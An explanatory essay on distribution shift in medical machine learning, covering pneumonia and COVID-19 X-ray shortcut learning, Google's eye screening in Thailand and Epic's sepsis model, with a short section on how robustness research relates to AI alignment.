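# Hospital, pandemic and field failures as an argument for distribution-shift research, and their link to AI alignment

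## What is distribution shift, and why can a model that tests well fail in use?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. Medical writers usually call it dataset shift. Developers fit a machine learning model to examples instead of writing it out rule by rule, and it tends to work best on cases that resemble those examples. It can do much worse on a different group of patients, on images from a different make of scanner, or a few years later. From about 2016, researchers cited failures of this kind in hospitals, in the COVID-19 pandemic and in field use to persuade machine learning researchers and their funders to work on reliability. They based their case on harm from present systems and did not mention long-term risks from AI.

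A model's accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar data. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, the best program for classifying skin lesions in a 2019 challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration had a balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the types of lesion) of 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a second set closer to the variety of clinical practice. Drops are also common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from April 2026, cites a systematic review of 86 image-reading algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on data from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a loss of 0.1 is a fifth of the range between them.

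### The assumption behind a test score

Write x for the input, say a chest X-ray, and y for the correct answer, say whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers collect n pairs of the two and search a family of candidate functions for the f with the smallest average error on them:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i))

Here L measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. A small error on those n patients is of little use in itself, since their diagnoses are already known. The developers want a small error on new patients, and the average above is a fair guide to that only if the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, call this the crucial assumption of the approach. Statisticians express it as the assumption that all the data are independent draws from one distribution.

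A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training examples and then fail on other patients, which is called overfitting. To detect this, developers set some of the data aside at random, train on the rest and measure the error on the part they kept back. This test cannot detect distribution shift, because a random split draws both parts from the same distribution. A high score is therefore good evidence about new patients from the same source, but weak evidence about anyone else. Dockès and colleagues point out that collecting more data from that source does not help either, since the larger sample has the same bias.

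The better check is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from an institution that did not supply its training data. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, a 2024 study of 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, used external data to show that the usual procedure overestimated accuracy by 20% on average. Dockès and colleagues note that external validation can also mislead. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere, two independent datasets will both have too few of them, and a model can pass both tests because neither includes enough severe cases.

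### Three forms of shift

In symbols, distribution shift is the case where

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

with p(x, y) standing for how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Stated this broadly, the problem has no solution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay exactly as they were. Nobody who had only the new pictures, without labels, could tell that anything had happened. Every method for coping with shift therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution stays put. There are two ways to split it into parts:

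p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

where p(y|x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x. The three standard forms of shift differ in which of these factors moves.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistical term for input variables.) A model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones is a rough example. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database, to predict who smoked, and predictions for older people were worse when the training sample was young. A model can fail even though the relation hasn't changed, because it has learned that relation only where it had data. A simple model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, may fit well in one region and badly in the next. The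 common repair is to weight each training example by p_use(x)/p_train(x), so that the examples most like future patients count most. In the smoking experiment, this helped a simple linear model but made a flexible one worse. Weighting can't help with a group that is missing from the training data, such as women in a dataset of men.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes, but each outcome looks the same as before, so p(x|y) is fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. The assumption that p(x|y) is fixed suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and those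 symptoms do not usually change as a disease spreads.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x). In the textbook's example, psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and a patient with the same symptoms can then get a different diagnosis. Strictly, label shift also changes p(y|x), since a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, so the term concept shift is most useful for changes that a new base rate does not explain. These changes seldom have an easy fix, and after a drastic change developers may have to collect new labels and retrain the model.

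Real cases mix these forms of shift. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict deaths in a Boston hospital from records of 2008 to 2019. During that period, the hospital switched from one international system of diagnosis codes (ICD-9) to its successor (ICD-10). The share of patients who died stayed stable, so there was no label shift. But some codes became more common and others less, which is covariate shift, and the link between certain codes and death changed, which is concept shift. The change in coding was enough to make the models worse, and they did best when their training and test years were both before or both after it.

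Two scanners can produce different images of the same chest, and in the notation above this looks like any other change in the inputs. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) therefore treat the patient's anatomy as a separate, unseen variable to distinguish a change in the patients ("population shift") from a change in the equipment ("acquisition shift"). The distinction matters in practice because engineers can try to make one scanner's images resemble another's, whereas a change in the patients calls for data on the new patients.

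### When a disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest form to show with numbers. Suppose first that 34% of patients have pneumonia, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have pneumonia) and 90% specificity (it clears 90 of every 100 who do not). Among 1,000 patients, it flags 306 of the 340 who have pneumonia and 66 of the 660 who do not. Of the 372 patients it flags, 306, or 82%, have pneumonia.

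Now move the classifier to a hospital where 1% of patients have pneumonia. These two rates are close to the ones that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reported for two American hospital systems. Of 1,000 patients 10 have the disease, and the classifier flags 9. Of the 990 others it flags 99. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, about 8%. With π for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is

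share of alarms that are correct = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The classifier is the same in both places, and so are its sensitivity, specificity and AUC. These measures depend only on how the model scores sick patients and how it scores healthy ones, and under label shift neither group looks any different. A developer who reports only the AUC will therefore not see that staff get eleven false alarms for every true one.

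This kind of failure is at least repairable, and without a single new diagnosis. In the second hospital the classifier raises an alarm for 10.8% of patients. The alarm rate must equal 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so

π = (0.108 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.01

which is the true rate of disease. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of diagnoses, with a table of the classifier's errors (the confusion matrix) in place of the two percentages, and prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. The classifier need not be accurate, but the matrix must be invertible, which with two outcomes means that the classifier has to do something other than guess. Once the new rate is known, Bayes' rule adjusts the model's probabilities and nobody has to retrain it.

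All of this depends on the shift being label shift. Suppose the second hospital also has a different scanner, which lowers the classifier's specificity from 90% to 85%. The classifier then raises an alarm for 15.75% of patients, and the same calculation gives a disease rate of 7.2%, about seven times the true figure. The hospital can't detect this error from the alarm rate alone, so it has to know something about why the data changed.

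### Spurious correlations

In a spurious correlation, a cue predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. Distribution shift can do far more damage to a model that relies on such a cue than to one that doesn't. Yet the model that relies on the cue can score higher on the usual test, which uses data from the same source as the training data.

Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 X-rays to a shared dataset. Hospital A treats many seriously ill people, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B.

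| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |
| Both | 320 | 1,680 |

Consider a classifier that has learned nothing about lungs. It detects only which hospital an X-ray came from, perhaps from the lettering in the corner of the image, and it gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. It flags 300 of the 320 pneumonia cases, a true positive rate of 0.94. It also flags 700 of the 1,680 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 0.42. For a classifier with only two possible scores, and with ties counted as half, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate:

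AUC = (0.9375 + 1 − 0.4167) / 2 ≈ 0.76

The classifier reaches an AUC of 0.76 only by telling the two hospitals apart, though the figure could be mistaken for modest medical skill. Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the classifier cannot rank a sick patient above a healthy one and its AUC is 0.5. At a third hospital with its own lettering, the cue would be useless. If the two original hospitals swapped patients, the AUC would fall to 0.24, well below chance.

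Training does not discourage this, because it lowers the average error, and in the pooled data the hospital does help predict who has pneumonia. A held-out test set drawn at random from the same pool has the same lettering and the same imbalance, so a classifier that uses the cue scores 0.76 there too. A real model would probably combine the cue with some real signs of disease, and its reliance on the cue would be harder to spot because the pooled score reflects both. Dockès and colleagues recommend computing scores site by site and keeping whole hospitals out of training. Either step would reveal that the classifier above depends on the cue.

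Deleting the suspect information is risky. Removing the effect of age from the smoking data made predictions worse in every comparison, including those where the age of the population had shifted, because age also carried real information about what the models were predicting.

Cues of this sort often come from the way people collect data. The textbook chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it took blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, without detecting the disease, and the company wasted the money it had spent. Castro and colleagues give a hypothetical case from prostate cancer, in which researchers train a model on sharp images of mostly younger men and hospitals then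 use it on older men with ordinary scanners. Age and image quality differ together, so the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

### From reliability to alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, though definitions vary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) notes that much current research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably serious and permanent loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, included anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, so the catastrophe would be early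 extinction rather than extinction itself.

In theory, robustness to distribution shift and AI alignment are closely related. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls a system robust if it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs, which makes robustness look like alignment under distribution shift. Robustness research long concentrated on artificial changes such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). Interest widened to naturally occurring shift as tests showed that protection against artificial changes often helped little or not at all with natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reported one such test, on 204 image classifiers. Some safety researchers had made the connection to shift early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei,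 Olah and colleagues, 2016) included distributional shift in its list of five problems.

However, shared terms are weak evidence that two fields study the same subject. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, complain that earlier discussions of the connection often relied on narrow cases or informal analogies. Their survey works out the mathematics for four areas of AI safety (security, fairness, trustworthiness and wide access to AI, which they call democracy), but not for alignment. A pneumonia classifier that relies on the lettering on an X-ray gives wrong answers but does not pursue a wrong goal, and it is far from obvious that fixing the first fault would help with the second.

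Papers that use hospital, pandemic and field failures to argue for distribution-shift research don't provide enough evidence by themselves to tell whether that argument connected mainstream reliability research to alignment or let the two develop separately. A researcher who worried about existential risk but chose not to mention it could write the same opening paragraph about misread X-rays as one who had never thought about it, but only the first would be using a near-term framing as a tactic.

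A lasting link between the fields should show up in what people did afterwards. One sign would be a method, test or definition from one field that helped with a problem in the other. Another would be researchers who moved between the fields or published in both, or reliability researchers who came to take existential risk seriously. A third would be funders who supported both kinds of work for connected reasons and continued after the first grants ran out. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a foundation could fund both fields for years while neither used the other's results.

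## Which hospital failures were cited, and what did they show?

Primary studies describe three hospital cases in enough detail to check. A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays was less accurate at other hospitals. A Google system for finding diabetic eye disease rejected many of the photographs that nurses took in Thai clinics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm made by the software company Epic Systems.

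A hospital failure makes the strongest argument for research on distribution shift if the system was in clinical use, it was shown to harm patients, and shift was the cause. None of the three cases meets all of these conditions. The X-ray study has the best evidence about the cause, but it was an experiment on stored images. The sepsis alarm ran in hundreds of hospitals, but the evidence that shift explains its failures is weaker than usually presented.

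### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, following the design of an earlier pneumonia detector called CheXNet. They then tested each version on images that it had not seen, with these AUCs:

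| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH model lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 at NIH. Both models also did a little worse in Indiana, but those differences could be due to chance.

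The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931, but only when the test pooled their patients. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the model trained there alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a useful cue. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

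They also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the corner would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

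Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network could tell without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers later found that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the make of scanner as a cue for pneumonia even within one hospital.

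This evidence doesn't yet prove that the pneumonia model used such cues, so Zech and colleagues tested it with artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients in each set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Because nothing else varied, this is good evidence that the imbalance made the model look much better at the hospitals that supplied its training data and caused it to do worse elsewhere.

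The comparisons between the real hospitals are harder to interpret. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Some of the difference between hospitals therefore came from how they defined pneumonia. The Indiana set contained only 39 positive images, too few to measure small drops in performance. The model trained on both hospitals' data did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model, so varied training data may have helped it on new patients, even though the pooled test greatly exaggerated its performance.

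No clinic used this model. Zech and colleagues called their task "simulated" and wrote only of "the potential for patient harm". They also described a fault that external validation could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network could learn to detect tubes, test well at every hospital that uses this treatment, and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. This spurious correlation would not depend on any shift between hospitals, and something similar seems to have happened with Epic's sepsis model.

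### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the photos elsewhere to be read. In the clinics studied in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), an ophthalmologist typically took one to two weeks to return results for photos that looked normal to the nurse. Google's deep learning system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

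Raumviboonsuk (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, had already tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, and it missed fewer cases than the human graders did. But the test used only gradable images, meaning images clear enough to judge, so it could not show how often a clinic would produce unclear ones.

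Beede's team visited eleven clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing nurses. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an MIT Technology Review article, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse, whose patients had been waiting since six in the morning, said the clinic could screen only ten people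 in the first two hours.

The photographs differed from the training data, mostly because of how people took them, so this counts as distribution shift (Castro and colleagues call it acquisition shift). But the model rejected the unfamiliar pictures rather than misreading them, which is arguably the right response to a picture too blurred or dark to judge. Much of the trouble came from the rule that every patient with a rejected image needed a referral. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team changed this rule during the study, so that eye specialists first looked at the rejected images together with the patient's records. That reduced unnecessary trips without any change to the model. The slow internet was unrelated to distribution shift.

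Later writers did not always separate these causes. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a paper on AI in places with few resources, says the system could not handle the clinics' pictures because of the images it was trained on, then attributes its failure to the developers' poor understanding of how the clinics worked. Both explanations are fair, but only the first supports a case for research on distribution shift.

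Nurses used the system on real patients who had agreed to take part in a supervised study, so it was in clinical use in a limited sense. Beede and colleagues reported that it led to travel, lost time and worry, but they did not report that anyone lost their sight or went without treatment because of it. Some nurses also saw benefits. Several said doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped the system's results would back them up.

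Accuracy in the field was good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective trial in the Thai national programme, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. A retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. Practical problems remained in 2022, when a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, listed slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators among the difficulties that still had no validated solution.

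### Epic's sepsis model before the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, an electronic health records company, released a model that uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed it on records from three healthcare organizations, which did not include Michigan's.

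*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alarm could have helped most.

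Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up, with a low alarm threshold and without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan used the threshold of 6 in practice and that it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The argument about the 183 patients is better. A model that mostly repeats what doctors already know can still be worth having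 if it catches a few people they missed, but staff would have had to deal with 38 alarms for each of those people.

All of these patients left the hospital before COVID-19 was identified, so the pandemic cannot explain the low score. An ordinary difference between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's training data might explain some of it, but so might at least two other factors.

Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped lead the validation of Epic's sepsis model, objected that Epic had trained it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although "people bill differently across services and hospitals" (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*). The validation used clinical criteria as well as diagnosis codes, and a model can look worse under a new definition of sepsis even if the patients are the same.

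The other is that the model partly detected what doctors were doing. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis. Part of this last drop may occur because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Even so, the fault resembles the chest-tube problem. The model would also have it at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so better methods for handling shift would not fix it.

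There is also some evidence of distribution shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists limited generalizability, the antibiotic inputs and the labels as possible causes of the poor results, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

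### The pandemic alerts and the 2021 letter

Michigan's hospital paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured the rise across four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

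Part of the rise from 9% to 21% came from having fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the people who stayed at home were healthier than those who remained. If none of them would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would equal 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. That would account for nearly half of the rise in the percentage, but not for the 410 extra alerts a day.

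Those extra alerts may have been false, because COVID-19 causes fever without the bacterial infection that hospitals usually look for in sepsis, or they may have been correct, because the wards were full of very sick people. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their count does not show whether the alerts were correct. They write that the alerts "could have resulted from dataset shift" and that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the higher percentage. The decision to pause was reasonable either way, since nurses who get more alerts than they can answer will miss some of the true ones.

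The figures from Kamran and colleagues show no sign that the pandemic ruined a model that had been working well. Their sample runs to the end of 2020 and so includes pandemic patients, yet the model's AUC of 0.62 is almost the same as the 0.63 from before the pandemic. This is only a rough check, because most of the sample predates COVID-19 and a moderate decline could be hidden in it.

A more definite version became famous. It appeared in July 2021 in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The letter's first example is Michigan, where the hospital had to deactivate the model during the pandemic "because of spurious alerting owing to changes in patients' demographic characteristics." In the next sentence, the letter attributes the problem to a change in the relation between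 fever and bacterial sepsis. The first explanation describes covariate shift and the second describes concept shift, and each calls for a different repair. The letter gives no figures for either shift or for the number of false alerts, though one of its authors had first-hand knowledge as chair of the committee that decided to deactivate the model.

Most of the letter is a checklist for clinicians and hospital committees, with examples of shift and ways to notice and correct it. It lists the chest X-ray study under changes in how common a disease is, with recalibration as the first remedy. That remedy fits the study poorly, because recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to a new disease rate without changing how it ranks patients, so it would not repair a model that ranks them by hospital. The whole letter is about the safe use of present-day clinical systems. Its authors had grants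 from the US Food and Drug Administration, the Sloan Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences.

Some later accounts conflated the validation study with the pandemic's effects. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes the test on 2018 and 2019 patients, then says the researchers blamed the pandemic, which began after the test period had ended. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 and attributes a later drop to changes in patients during COVID-19. The model had already performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic, but a reader of either article would conclude that a good model failed when conditions changed.

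Doctors can recognize sepsis without an alarm, and usually did, so the 67% of cases that the model missed did not all go untreated. The Michigan studies measured accuracy and the number of alerts, not injuries or deaths. Two results suggest a benefit. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose doctors saw the model's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A model that ranks patients badly overall could still help if it prompts staff to treat some of them earlier.

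### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible model (many small decision trees added together), and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the new version of the sepsis model through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's, while the old version ran silently in the background for comparison. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. That was roughly twice the share for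 the old one, but most flagged patients still did not have sepsis. All four systems had used the old version for live alerts until they installed the new one, so Michigan must have switched it back on at some point after famously switching it off in April 2020.

Differences between hospitals remained even after local tuning. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses.

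It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and all four systems had tuned their copies, so there was no untuned copy to compare them with. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that shift had been the old model's main problem. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model, and that more than 100 organizations still used the original.

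## What did the pandemic and field use add to the case?

The pandemic added many examples to the hospital cases, and the X-ray models of 2020 show unusually clearly how a spurious correlation gets into a dataset. There was still little evidence of harm, because most of the COVID-19 models were research projects, and the firms whose shopping and fraud models went wrong in spring 2020 gave reporters anecdotes rather than error rates. Field use added a fatal crash in Arizona, which official investigators blamed mainly on people, and a careful experiment with wildlife cameras.

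### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers who wanted to train a network to recognize COVID-19 had large archives of X-rays from before the pandemic but only a few hundred public images of infected patients. Many took their positive and negative images from separate sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did the same to find out what such networks learn. They took negative images from the NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used, and positive images from an online collection of 408, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers.

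This is an extreme version of the earlier example of two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, where a classifier that recognized only the hospital reached an AUC of 0.76. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a network can reach an AUC of 1 by recognizing the source from the lettering, the borders or the way patients stand.

DeGrave's team also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer. All of its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, though the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, in a different period. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both, with these AUCs:

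| Trained on | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%. Simpler models did no better. Concept shift could also have explained the gap. Papers tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with clear lungs can test positive. To check this, the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

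To find the cues, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the image edges and the heart's outline. Next, the team trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network altered the lungs, as it should, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the borders.

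In the most direct test, the researchers edited a pair of X-rays by hand, swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. The marker was a strong cue but not the only one, since the network still gave the positive image about a 99% probability of COVID-19 after the swap.

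The view of the X-ray was another possible cue. Radiographers often take the image from the front when a patient is too ill to move into the usual position. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones were taken from the front, so a rule based only on the view would have an AUC of about 0.77. In the other dataset, this view was less common in the online collection (26%) than in the NIH archive (40%), so the same rule would probably do slightly worse than guessing.

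Some cues carry over to new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network that can tell a patient's sex will look better than it should at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on new data, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from cues that carried over, so "minority" is a reasonable inference.

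DeGrave's team tested models it had trained itself, not the published ones. He told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers seldom released trained models and instead "give out directions for how they made their models". The team trained hundreds of variants to cover the range of networks that such directions could produce. The study is strong evidence against the published methods, but weaker evidence about any particular published model.

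The team mainly proposed collecting better data, with each hospital supplying both positive and negative images. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of methods for handling shift, trains a network to disregard where its data came from. It can't help here because the source and the diagnosis coincide, so removing information about one also removes information about the other. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports the emphasis on data. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

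### How many of the models were fit for use?

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 on models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 appeared relevant from their titles and abstracts and 320 remained after the reviewers read the full texts. Of these, 62 documented their methods well enough to pass a quality check. The reviewers considered none of the models in those 62 papers to be of potential clinical use.

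Most of the 2,212 papers were excluded as off topic, and the 258 that failed the last check left out details such as how the developers had chosen the final model. The reviewers said that failing this check was no judgement on whether the models worked. Only their verdict on the 62 papers that passed concerns substance, and it is poor. Forty-eight of those papers tested their models only on data from the original source. Sixteen took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. One reported an external test on a dataset that included images used to train its model.

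*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered a wider field, including models that use age, symptoms and blood tests. The first update, with searches up to April 2020, covered 66 models, 34 of which diagnosed COVID-19 from images. The reviewers rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias and advised against using any of them. The final version, in July 2022, analysed only prognosis and covered 606 new models or tests of existing ones. The reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

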